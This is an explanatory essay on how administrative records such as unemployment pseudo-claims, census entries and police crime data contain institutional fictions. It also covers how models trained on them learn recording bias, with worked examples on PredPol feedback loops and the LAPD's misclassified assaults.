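# Training AI on administrative records that encode institutional fictions

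## What an institutional fiction is and how a model learns it

Governments and companies keep records to do work such as paying benefits, closing police cases and collecting loans. Developers often train machine-learning models on these records because they are plentiful and already include an outcome, such as "fraud" or "repaid", that a model can learn to predict. The recorded outcome does not always describe what happened. It may depend more on the options on a form, a target that an office had to meet, or where inspectors chose to look. A model trained on these records reproduces such outcomes, and its users may mistake its output for a finding about people.

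A dispute over US unemployment data in April 2025 concerned entries of this sort. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then led, said on X that it had surveyed unemployment claims since 2020. *Elon Musk's DOGE is claiming victory after uncovering $382 million in unemployment* (Sedensky, 2025) reports that DOGE counted 24,500 claimants over 115, who had received $59 million; 28,000 children between one and five, who had received $254 million; and 9,700 people with birth dates more than 15 years in the future, who had received $69 million. Musk reposted the figures and complained of tax dollars going to "fake people born in the future".

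Former Labor Department officials replied that state agencies had entered the impossible dates themselves. During the pandemic, fraudsters had filed large numbers of claims under stolen Social Security numbers, and a fraudulent claim left on a victim's number could later block an honest one. *Identity Verification for Unemployment Insurance UI Claims* (2021), the U.S. Department of Labor's guidance to state agencies, describes one remedy. After determining that a claim was fraudulent, a state could move all the impostor's information to a new "pseudo claim record," which cleared the victim's number and kept the data for later analysis. States chose to mark these records with impossible birth dates, which the guidance does not mention. Evermore (2025), an unemployment insurance specialist who had worked at the department, explained that a dummy birth date lets staff retrieve all the known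 frauds at once.

So the birth dates were false and the fraud was real, but the states had already caught it. The Labor Department still stood by DOGE's announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Overhypes Unemployment Audit Result, Ex-Labor Officials Say* (2025). DOGE gave no details of its method, so the officials' explanation rests on their knowledge of the practice, not on a comparison of DOGE's list with the states' files.

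There was also a precedent in Michigan. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA Needs to Incorporate Data Analytics Capability to Improve Oversight* (2023) reported that the state had paid claims to 58.5 percent of its residents aged 100 or older, against an average of 1.2 percent in 46 other states. In the department's *Response to Draft Alert Memorandum* (2023), a senior official replied that, by the state's own account, about 90 percent of the records were pseudo records with deliberately aged birth dates. The auditors said they had received no evidence for that share and that, even if it was right, Michigan had still paid its centenarians at nearly five times the average rate. Some of the records may well have been undetected fraud, and nobody could distinguish those from the pseudo records by the date field alone.

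An administrative record is an entry an organisation makes in the course of its work, such as an arrest, a benefit debt or a loan status. An institutional fiction is a record an organisation treats as fact even though a category, an incentive or an enforcement choice determined its content. The state employees who typed in the pseudo-claim dates did not believe them, but the dates became an institutional fiction when a second organisation read them as ages. This happens easily because people seldom ask how an official file was produced. In *Record keeping and the Intake process in a Public Welfare Agency*, a study of how welfare staff process applications, Zimmerman (1969) observed that records matter largely because people regard them as "official, authoritative accounts".

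A model trained on the same files to detect fraud could also go wrong, by relying on impossible birth dates. These would predict fraud almost perfectly in the training data but would be useless on a new claim, because a state adds such a date only after it has established the fraud.

### Three sources of the gap between record and fact

Sometimes the available categories do not fit the case. *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* (Liu and boyd, 2026) describes a census enumerator (a temporary worker who collects answers door to door) who regularly met people who called themselves Puerto Rican and neither Hispanic nor white. Her software required entries for race and Hispanic origin, so she marked these people as white and Hispanic and added Puerto Rican as a sub-category, where the interface allowed it. Later counts of white Hispanic residents will therefore include people who had rejected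 both descriptions.

Incentives can distort entries even when the categories fit well enough. The Census Bureau has at times paid enumerators by the piece, and some of them invented households. The bureau calls this curbstoning, after workers who allegedly sat on the curb and made up answers. It punishes enumerators it catches and throws out their data.

The enforcement choice concerns where an organisation looks. US states can send their unemployment claims to a shared system, the Integrity Data Hub, which compares them to find people who have claimed in several states at once. The Inspector General's auditors repeated the comparison with their own data for September 2020. At the same threshold, the hub had flagged only 39.7 percent of the potentially improper claims the auditors found, because participating states had not consistently shared complete data. Whether a suspicious claim was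 flagged therefore depended partly on what the state had chosen to submit. Similarly, when analysts use arrests to measure offending, the results depend partly on where the police look.

### Good reasons for bad records

The sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner argued in 1967 that staff may keep poor records for sound reasons rather than out of carelessness. Their chapter "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", in Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, describes their attempt to use a psychiatric outpatient clinic's files to study how it selected patients for treatment. Much of the information they needed was missing. They concluded that clinicians wrote for colleagues who knew how the clinic worked and could fill in the rest, not for researchers who wanted to count patients. Clinicians also wrote so that the file could later be used to show, if anyone asked,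 that clinic and patient had dealt with each other properly. Recording each further item took time, and its future use was uncertain.

Liu and boyd extend this argument from gaps in the files to outright falsehoods, with evidence from two bureaucracies. Liu spent ten months between 2019 and 2021 with three grassroots committees in a northern Chinese city that the paper calls Meritown. The committees organised volunteering for a national campaign, and the city accepted an event only if it involved more than 15 people, lasted more than 90 minutes and came with photographs and digital check-ins. boyd studied the 2020 US census for four years, partly from inside the Census Bureau. Each also conducted more than a hundred interviews. They distinguish four moments when an entry can move away from the fact, or back towards it.

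Front-line staff carry out *creation*. Most of the volunteering in Meritown did take place, but few events met the standard, so staff recorded them as longer than they were and brought passers-by, and occasionally Liu, into the group photographs. One committee used a phone app to erase a rubbish heap from a picture, then submitted the picture as proof of a clean-up.

*Correction* happens higher up and makes records agree with the rules, which may or may not make them agree with the facts. When census staff find a three-year-old listed as the "parent" of a 37-year-old, they assume a mistake and reverse the relationship. For decades, when two men were listed as married, they also changed the recorded sex of one to female. In Meritown, provincial inspectors asked in June 2021 for sign-in sheets that the city had never required, and officials spent weeks forging signatures for events that had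 really occurred.

Supervisors may also accept reports they know to be false, which Liu and boyd call *collusion*. A township official went to inspect a volunteer event that the committee had reported as still in progress and found that everyone had left. She let the matter pass and told the committee worker to "fake something that is more convincing" next time, in case a higher office selected that entry for inspection.

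*Augmentation* covers later additions and edits. The most respectable examples come from the census. When a household does not respond, the Census Bureau imputes the missing data, which means estimating it from other sources. Utah sued to stop this after the 2000 census. A senior demographer at the bureau pointed out that leaving the household blank was statistically the same as imputing zero residents, and the Supreme Court ruled in the bureau's favour. The bureau also smooths ages, because too many people report one that ends in 0 or 5. This makes the published distribution more accurate, although it makes some individual records less accurate.

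Liu and boyd conclude from these cases that officials routinely care more about what data do than about what they represent, and that inaccurate data can be useful. "All data are fake, but some are useful", they write, adapting a well-known remark about statistical models. The census case supports this conclusion better than the Chinese case. Imputation estimates a real quantity, the number of residents, and the bureau publishes error rates. The Meritown photographs served only to satisfy the next office up, and one township official told Liu that he no longer knew which state figures to trust. An entry can evidently be useful to the organisation that makes it and misleading to everyone else. Two ethnographies also cannot establish how common such practices are across government.

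Much of the research on false official data treats a wrong entry as an error to correct. Liu and boyd call this the problem-oriented approach. Researchers who take this approach see false data as a sign of corruption or weak control and look for ways to detect and prevent it. Some, for instance, have tested national counts of COVID-19 deaths for suspiciously low variation. The approach rests on an everyday idea of what a record is. Raffel's *Records as Phenomena*, a thesis on medical files, describes this idea as a one-way relation in which the event should produce the record, but neither the record nor its writer should produce the event.

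This view has considerable merit when the entry concerns a particular person. Someone whose file contains a false debt gains nothing from its usefulness to the office. Liu and boyd accept much of the point. They propose that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes, so decisions on eligibility or sanctions may need tighter checks on each record than population statistics do. For machine learning, this qualification matters more than the slogan, because a model that scores people one at a time works from individual entries, the level at which smoothing and imputation sacrifice accuracy. The training data also normally includes only the value of an entry, not the clerk's reason for it.

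### How a model learns the record

Most risk-scoring models are trained by supervised learning. The developer assembles past cases, each with inputs, such as a claimant's age, address and payment history, and a label, the outcome that the model is to predict. The model uses a set of adjustable numbers to compute a prediction for each case. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the predictions with the labels and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. The developer then measures accuracy on cases not used in training, but these usually come from the same records. If the labels are systematically wrong, the test labels are wrong in the same way, and the model gets a high accuracy score for repeating the error.

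*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y\* for the outcome that decision-makers care about but the data do not contain, and Y for the proxy label, the recorded outcome that the model predicts instead. Developers have used re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness and the cost of care for medical need. The records behind such labels contain earlier decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that these decisions reflect a mixture of institutional policy, priority categories and human discretion.

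How far Y can drift from Y\* is a matter of simple arithmetic. A person can acquire an entry in two ways: the thing happened and the organisation recorded it, or the thing did not happen and the organisation recorded it anyway. The recorded rate in a group is therefore

r = p·d + (1 − p)·f

where p is the true rate, d is the recording rate (the chance that a true case ends up in the record) and f is the rate of false entries among people for whom the thing is not true.

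In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom committed fraud. The organisation checks group A closely and records half of its fraud cases, but it records only a fifth of those in group B. It also wrongly marks 1 percent of the honest people in each group as fraudulent, or 9 of 900. Group A ends up with 50 + 9 = 59 fraud entries and group B with 20 + 9 = 29.

| Group | True rate p | Recording rate d | False-entry rate f | Recorded rate r |
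|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| D | 25% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

Given enough data and a standard training objective, the best attainable prediction for each group is its recorded rate. A model that fits the record perfectly will therefore score members of group A as about twice as risky as members of group B, although the two groups commit fraud equally often. The algorithm is not defective, and a more powerful one would only match the recorded rates of 5.9 and 2.9 more closely. Deleting the group from the inputs helps little if an address or some other input reveals it. Entries are also more reliable in group A, where about 85 percent are correct, than in group B, where 69 percent are.

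Groups C and D are the reverse case. Fraud is two and a half times as common in D as in C, but the recorded rates are identical, so a model trained on the records will rank the groups as equal.

Someone who has only the records cannot tell which of these situations applies. If there are no false entries, the equation becomes r = p·d. A recorded rate of 5 percent then fits a true rate of 10 percent with half the cases recorded, 25 percent with a fifth recorded, or any other pair with the same product. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More records of the same kind would not solve it, because they would make the estimate of r more precise but leave p and d as uncertain as before.

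Information from outside the ordinary process can help. The auditors' comparison with the Integrity Data Hub gives a rough idea of d for one type of suspicious claim, though only relative to what the auditors' method could find. The Labor Department's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme also investigates a sample of paid and denied claims in the regular unemployment programmes. Its estimate of the fraud rate was 8.57 percent for the year to June 2021, up from 3.17 percent the year before. This kind of estimate is direct evidence about p because it does not depend on which claims had already aroused suspicion.

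### Random error, label bias and selective labels

Some gaps between record and fact do more damage than others. Random errors are unrelated to who the person is, so d and f are the same for every group. Village officials in Meritown often kept their lists by hand, and the township staff who typed them up misread names and skipped lines. If such slips fall evenly, the recorded rates may be too low or too high, but the groups stay in the same order. With d at 50 percent and f at 1 percent throughout, true fraud rates of 10 and 20 percent become recorded rates of 5.9 and 10.8 percent. The group with more fraud still has the higher recorded rate, though by a smaller margin. The order holds as long as a true case is more likely than a false one to produce an entry. Methods that correct for wrong labels can then recover the true rates if the developer has a reasonable estimate of d and f.

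Label bias is a gap that differs systematically between kinds of people or places, as between groups A and B. It is more serious than random error because the model learns a difference in recording as if it were a difference in conduct. If a developer assumes the error is random and applies the same correction to everyone, the corrected figures will still be distorted.

With selective labels, some outcomes are missing. A lender learns whether people repay only if it grants them a loan, so the applicants it refused have no repayment history and the equation has no r for them. Unemployment insurance records had a similar gap. Some states asked identity questions before a claim entered the benefit system and turned away applicants who could not answer. In its 2021 guidance, the U.S. Department of Labor acknowledged that states had no way to report these denials. The people turned away presumably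 included both impostors and honest claimants, and a model trained on the claims that entered the system would have no data on any of them.

In practice, a missing outcome is often treated as a zero, much as it would have been for the households that Utah wanted the census to leave out. An agency that investigates one claim in twenty may store the other nineteen as "no fraud found", and a developer may read that as "no fraud". The selective labels then act as label bias. Wherever the agency investigates less, d is lower, and the people there look more honest than they are.

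## Predicting crime from where police have looked

Police records depend on where officers patrol, much as an agency's fraud records depend on whom it investigates. Police departments in the United States and elsewhere have used these records to forecast crime and plan patrols. Officers then record offences in the places they are sent to patrol, and the next forecast uses those records too.

### What the software takes in and puts out

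PredPol was the best-known product for forecasting crime by place. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) describe the algorithm in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, and two of them co-founded the company. The software uses the type, place and time of each crime that police record, but no data about individuals. It divides the city into 150-by-150-metre squares and scores each one using the past 365 days of records. Before a shift, officers receive a map of the 20 highest-scoring squares, which they patrol when they have time to spare.

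The score of square n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μₙ is the square's long-run rate of recorded crime and the sum runs over earlier crimes there, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the score by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed that depends on ω. The number θ is how many further crimes one crime sets off on average. Seismologists use the same kind of formula for aftershocks. It suits burglary because burglaries tend to recur near the same address.

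Both parts of the score come entirely from recorded crime. A square where most offences go unrecorded therefore gets a low score.

### Drug crime in Oakland

No city has a complete list of its crimes, so researchers can't check police records against one. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) instead studied drug use in Oakland, California, because a national health survey collects data on drug use. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining the survey with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents who match the city's demographic make-up.

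The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but the drug arrests in police records clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across races. This simulation involved no feedback, since it added no crimes to the records. In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that officers would observe 20 percent more crime in any square they targeted, and added these crimes to the data for later days. The predicted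 crime rate in targeted squares kept rising further above the rate elsewhere.

PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. A company representative told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that the company left out drug offences because officers could enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021), a news site that later analysed PredPol's targeting, also noted that the Oakland study did not involve predictions that police had received.

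The researchers replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They had chosen drug crime because an independent survey existed, and they expected any reasonable model to produce similar predictions from the same data. They also explained that their article had referred to arrests for simplicity, though the data included incidents that led to no arrest. Another objection was that people do not always take drugs at home, where the study had placed them. The researchers answered that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents concerned possession. A home address is still a poor guide to the remaining third, which includes street dealing. The study is good evidence of what the algorithm does with skewed records, but much weaker evidence of what PredPol did in the cities that bought it.

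### The feedback loop as an urn

More data might be expected to correct a bad start. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically why this can fail. Their model has one police officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day has three steps:

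1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the estimate of district A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. The aim is to patrol each district in proportion to its crime. A generous assumption in the model is that the officer finds crime at each district's true rate.

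Suppose the districts are identical and any visit has a 10 percent chance of turning up a crime. An even split of patrols would be right, but the urn has no tendency toward one. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. On average, that value equals the starting share. If police begin with 80 recorded crimes in A and 20 in B, A will get about 80 percent of patrols in the long run, give or take a few points, although it has no more crime than B. The officer finds more crime in A only by going there more often, and the urn includes no correction for the number of visits.

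Now suppose that the chance is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4 percent. If x is A's current share of the balls, the probability that the next new ball belongs to A is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

This is smaller than x whenever the urn contains both colours. At x = 50 percent, it is 47.6 percent. A's share therefore drifts down. Ensign and colleagues prove that it goes to zero, so a difference of one percentage point in crime eventually sends every patrol to B.

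The proof describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. If the urn starts with equal and fairly large numbers of balls and never loses any, B's total has to grow roughly 31-billion-fold before patrols reach a nine-to-one split. Larger differences in crime speed this up, as does discarding old records, which PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime, removing about 1 percent of the balls each day. The simulation converged on sending every patrol to the first district, which had only 56.7 percent of the two districts' estimated drug use.

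Real databases also contain crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes get equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the first district about 60 percent of patrols. This is much closer to 56.7 percent, but it depends on residents everywhere reporting crime at the true rate.

The researchers' correction discounts crimes that officers discover in places they visit often. Suppose an officer visits one of two districts each day, choosing A 90 percent of the time, and has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime on each visit to either district. Over 1,000 days, the officer will find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction discards 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's, which leaves about nine in each. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people whom their sampling method was more likely to select.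 A department could apply the correction without access to the software's code, because the correction changes only the input data. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, forecasts made with the correction fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

The correction removes differences in the recording rate d in the record equation that come from the number of patrols. It does not correct for officers who find more crime per visit in one district because they search more people there, or for residents who seldom call the police. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail in such cases.

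### Records from unlawful policing

Some police data come from illegal policing, a worse origin than uneven patrols. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) found 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed prediction systems during periods when federal investigators, courts or other official bodies documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct were available to the prediction system. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

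The link is clearest in Chicago. In 2017 the US Department of Justice reported that the city's police had a pattern of unconstitutional force that disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents. Since 2012 the department had used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The inputs included arrests for drugs, weapons and violence, whether or not a conviction followed. The data the city released in 2017 covered 398,684 people, and 56 percent of Black men under 30 in Chicago had a score. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that an early version had not reduced gun violence. It also found that people on the list were 50 percent more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the form officers fill out after a street stop, in the following year. The list therefore appears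 to have led police to create new records about the people on it.

In New Orleans, the Justice Department reported in 2011 that police had made unlawful stops and arrests, and that differences in offending could not plausibly explain the size of the racial disparity in youth arrests. A year later the city began to use software from the data company Palantir to analyse gang violence and forecast crime. Officials' slides list police reports, calls for service and field interview cards among the software's data sources. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned these data. According to city documents, the system identified the victims and perpetrators of violence as overwhelmingly young, male and African American, the group that police had disproportionately targeted. The researchers suspect that the two are connected but accept that other explanations are possible.

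The link in Maricopa County, Arizona, is more speculative. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the office had its own prediction system, but four cities in the county had used or tested one. One of them, Mesa, signed a contract with PredPol in 2016 and also used a regional platform that contained the sheriff's data. Whether Mesa passed any of those data to PredPol remains unconfirmed.

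These cases show that unlawful policing and prediction systems overlapped, and that Chicago's system used arrest records directly. They do not measure how the suspect records affected the predictions. To measure that, outsiders would have needed to run a system with and without those records, but departments and vendors had disclosed too little for them to do so.

### The Los Angeles field trials

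Evidence from actual patrols comes mainly from PredPol's founders. Mohler and colleagues ran an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the algorithm independently made maps of squares to patrol, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. The experiment covered 510 days, excluding those when the analyst was away.

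The algorithm was better at anticipating recorded crime. In one division, 4.7 percent of crimes occurred in the algorithm's squares and 2.1 percent in the analyst's, each measured on days when officers did not have that map. Crime also fell as officers spent more time in the algorithm's squares, by an estimated 7.4 percent at the average level of patrol. The estimate for the analysts' maps was 3.5 percent and not statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) later conceded in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that these estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had.

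That paper also found no significant difference between algorithm days and comparison days in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled on algorithm days, but recorded crime was also higher in those squares. Arrests per recorded crime were similar on both kinds of day in two divisions. In the third, they were lower on algorithm days, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent.

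This is useful evidence that the software did not immediately make arrests more discriminatory than existing practice, but weak evidence about whether existing practice was fair. The Los Angeles analysts also worked from maps of recorded crime, so skewed records could have affected both arms of the trial similarly. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

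The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated within the same division, so crimes that officers recorded on algorithm days also entered the data behind the analyst's next map. And the forecasts covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, for which police depend heavily on victims' reports.

### Victims' reports

PredPol made this last point its main defence. It described its input as "victim data" and excluded drug offences and traffic citations, which depend more on what officers choose to pursue. The defence has some merit. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for about 80 percent of reports to the police, and officers on the scene for about 6 percent. Brantingham and colleagues accept that such data may still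 create a feedback loop, but argue that it would lead police towards places where residents ask for help.

Victims report crime at different rates in different places. For crimes that police learn about through reports, the recording rate is the chance that someone reports the crime multiplied by the chance that police then record it, and both can vary. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which residents who saw the police as legitimate were more willing to report. In Maricopa County, the Justice Department concluded that the sheriff's conduct had built a "wall of distrust" that discouraged victims and witnesses from coming forward. Biased policing can therefore lower recorded crime in the community it targets. Richardson and colleagues note, however, that a 2018 National Academies review left open whether calls for service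 are racially biased.

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá, using survey data on how often residents of each district suffered crimes and reported them. Predicted hotspots moved away from some districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts where victims reported more. For example, if one district has 150 burglaries and residents report 30 percent, police learn of 45. A second district with 100 burglaries and a reporting rate of 60 percent produces 60 reports, so it looks worse. The first district then gets too few patrols, a harm that studies of over-policing can miss.

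This gap remains a problem in recent research. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses data from Baltimore, treats the police database as a complete list of crimes and applies the same reporting probability to every neighbourhood. The paper acknowledges that the first assumption is untrue and that different reporting rates would change the results. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses a model to audit the records instead of forecasting crime. It groups similar areas and looks for those where reporting differs from the rest of the group. Auditors can use these differences to decide where to look, but they are not estimates of the missing crime.

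### When biased searches make a model lenient

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of repeating it. Their main example is police searches, where the labels are selective because the data show whether a pedestrian carried contraband only if an officer searched that person.

Imagine two groups of 100 pedestrians. In each, 20 people behave suspiciously and 10 of them carry contraband. The other 80 behave normally and four of them carry it. The true rate is thus 14 percent in both groups. Officers can see behaviour, but the database does not include it. They search only the suspicious people in group 1, but they are prejudiced against group 2 and search everyone in it. What a model learns then depends on its label:

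| What the model learns to predict | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using searched people only | 50% | 14% |
| Whether officers search the person | 20% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting unsearched people as having none | 10% | 14% |

In the first row, the group that suffered the prejudice looks safer because officers searched only the riskiest members of group 1, so searches of that group succeeded more often. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that, under their assumptions, greater prejudice against a group makes a model trained on this label more favourable to that group. With the other two labels, the model inherits the prejudice.

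They checked the result in a simulation based on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They varied the bias in the training data by treating some searches as if they had never happened. The results for all three labels matched the theory.

The bias reverses only if officers notice something informative that the database lacks and their prejudice takes the form of a lower threshold for searching one group. The search result must also be accurate, which it is not when officers plant or ignore evidence, the kind of conduct that concerns Richardson and colleagues. A reversed bias is still an error, and the model in the example overestimates the risk in group 1 by a factor of more than three.

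The result applies less well to place-based forecasts. If officers never visit a district, they discover no crimes there, and the software counts this as zero crime. This resembles the case in the last row of the table, where the model inherits the bias.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Courts and parole authorities also use risk scores for individuals, which often predict re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. Arrests for violence may seem a better proxy than drug arrests, because police have less freedom to ignore violence. Fogliato and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) by examining how often violent offences led to an arrest.

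The arrest rate varied substantially by offence and place. For assault and robbery, it was generally higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. One explanation the researchers discuss is that police devote fewer resources to the least serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. A model trained only on these arrests would tend to understate the risk of Black offenders relative to White ones, the reverse of the pattern in Oakland's drug records.

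Fogliato and colleagues do not present this as a general rule. In their regressions, the size and even the direction of the association between race and arrest changed with the sample of crimes. Where arrests are rare, as for some sex offences, a risk score may severely underestimate the chance of reoffending. Because the errors in arrest labels vary this much by offence and place, no single correction for race would fix them.

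### Use and regulation in 2026

Several of the systems in these studies no longer operate. New Orleans cancelled its Palantir contract in 2018, Chicago retired the Strategic Subject List in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

The practice has continued in other forms. *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (Cushing, 2026) relays a finding by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol runs secretive units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. Any contraband found in these stops would again be evidence only of what the chosen drivers were carrying. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes police departments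 that also use AI to draft reports, analyse evidence and manage body-camera footage. The drafts matter here because police reports are a source of later training data.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. Systems that predict individual offending using other information as well may still be lawful, but the Act classes them as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality and human oversight. The ban would not normally stop a European police force from using software like PredPol, because forecasts about places generally do not assess a particular person.

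## Crimes and tickets recorded to meet targets

Uneven patrols affect which crimes police discover, and targets can affect what police record. A city looks safer when its police record fewer serious crimes, and officers look busier when they record more tickets. Richardson and colleagues included deliberately manipulated crime statistics in their definition of dirty data. In Los Angeles and Connecticut, outsiders found thousands of wrong entries by comparing records, though most of the errors they could explain had mundane causes rather than manipulation.

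### Serious assaults filed as minor ones

American police departments count crimes under definitions set by the FBI. The headline statistics include "Part I" crimes, such as murder, robbery and burglary, but leave out most "Part II" offences. *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, sets out the FBI's test for assault, which can fall in either group. An assault is aggravated, and belongs in Part I, if the attacker used or threatened to use a dangerous weapon or caused a serious injury, such as a fracture or a cut that needs stitches. In a limited number of other cases, an intent to cause serious injury is enough. Any other assault is simple and belongs in Part II. A clerk who codes an aggravated assault as a simple one therefore removes a violent crime from the city's headline total.

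In August 2014 the Los Angeles Times reported that the city's police department (LAPD) had filed nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in the year to September 2013. Correct filing would have raised the number of aggravated assaults by 14 percent. According to *lapd-crime-classification-analysis* (Los Angeles Times, 2015), the code the reporters published, they then had to sort more than 400,000 crimes to cover the years from 2005 to 2012.

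*How we reported this story* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) explains how the reporters used the written descriptions of crimes to check the codes. They trained machine-learning classifiers on data from their first investigation to learn which key words marked an assault as serious or minor. They then ran the classifiers on the older records to look for errors. For example, a description that mentioned a stabbing would conflict with a code for simple assault.

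To test the results, the reporters checked by hand a random sample of nearly 2,400 minor crimes, stratified by type of crime. The police had correctly filed 24 percent of the incidents that the classifiers flagged, so the reporters lowered their estimate of errors by that share. For example, 1,000 flagged incidents would count as about 760 errors.

The Los Angeles Times estimated in *LAPD underreported serious assaults, skewing crime stats for 8 years* (2015) that the LAPD had filed 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences. Including them would have raised the city's reported violent crime by 7 percent and its reported serious assaults by 16 percent. In one 2009 case, a woman stabbed her boyfriend in the stomach with a six-inch kitchen knife. A court convicted her of assault with a deadly weapon, but the department's database still listed the crime as a simple assault.

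The true number may well be higher. The reporters had to leave out nearly a third of all minor assaults, 84,000 incidents, because the records had no description. Their account of the method also describes a correction for cases wrongly flagged as misfiled, but none for misfiled cases that the classifiers missed.

Staff of the Inspector General, a civilian watchdog, read the reports in 3,856 Part II cases from 2008 to 2014 and concluded that about 9 percent of simple assaults should have been classified as aggravated. The city records three to four times as many simple assaults as aggravated ones, so these errors, together with cases misfiled under other minor offences, meant that the true number of aggravated assaults was about 36 percent higher than reported. The LAPD's own audits had also found undercounts, including a 2012 audit published in *LAPD records reveal flaws in crime reporting*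 (Los Angeles Times).

| Who checked | Period | Increase in serious assaults after correction |
|---|---|---|
| LAPD audit | One month, in a 2012 audit | about 10% |
| Los Angeles Times | Year to September 2013 | 14% |
| Los Angeles Times | 2005 to autumn 2012 | 16% |
| LAPD audit | 2014 | 23% |
| Inspector General | 2008 to 2014 | about 36% |

Some of the spread probably comes from the different standards the checks applied. After the 2014 story, the LAPD consulted the FBI and learned that its definition of serious injury was too narrow and that it had wrongly left out most cases in which an attacker only displayed a weapon. The Inspector General's staff applied the clarified rules to earlier years. They did not look for simple assaults filed as aggravated, but department audits put these at about 6 percent of aggravated assaults, which would reduce the net undercount to roughly 30 percent.

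### Pressure from above and missing codes

Current and retired officers complained to the newspaper that captains pressed them to meet goals for reducing crime, and said this pressure could lead to manipulated data. Michel Moore, the assistant chief who oversaw the crime-tracking system, defended holding captains accountable but acknowledged that some supervisors found the weekly meetings on crime trends "too pressure-cooked".

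The Inspector General's explanation was mostly about how reports were categorised. Officers gave each report a title from the California Penal Code, a records clerk turned the title into a crime code, and a computer turned the code into an FBI category. These categories did not always match. The database had no code for felony battery, a California offence that covers beatings that cause serious injury. Clerks tended to enter "battery" instead, which the computer counted as a simple assault. If a kidnapper threatened a victim with a gun, officers usually titled the report "kidnap", an offence the FBI's programme does not track, so the assault was left out of the statistics.

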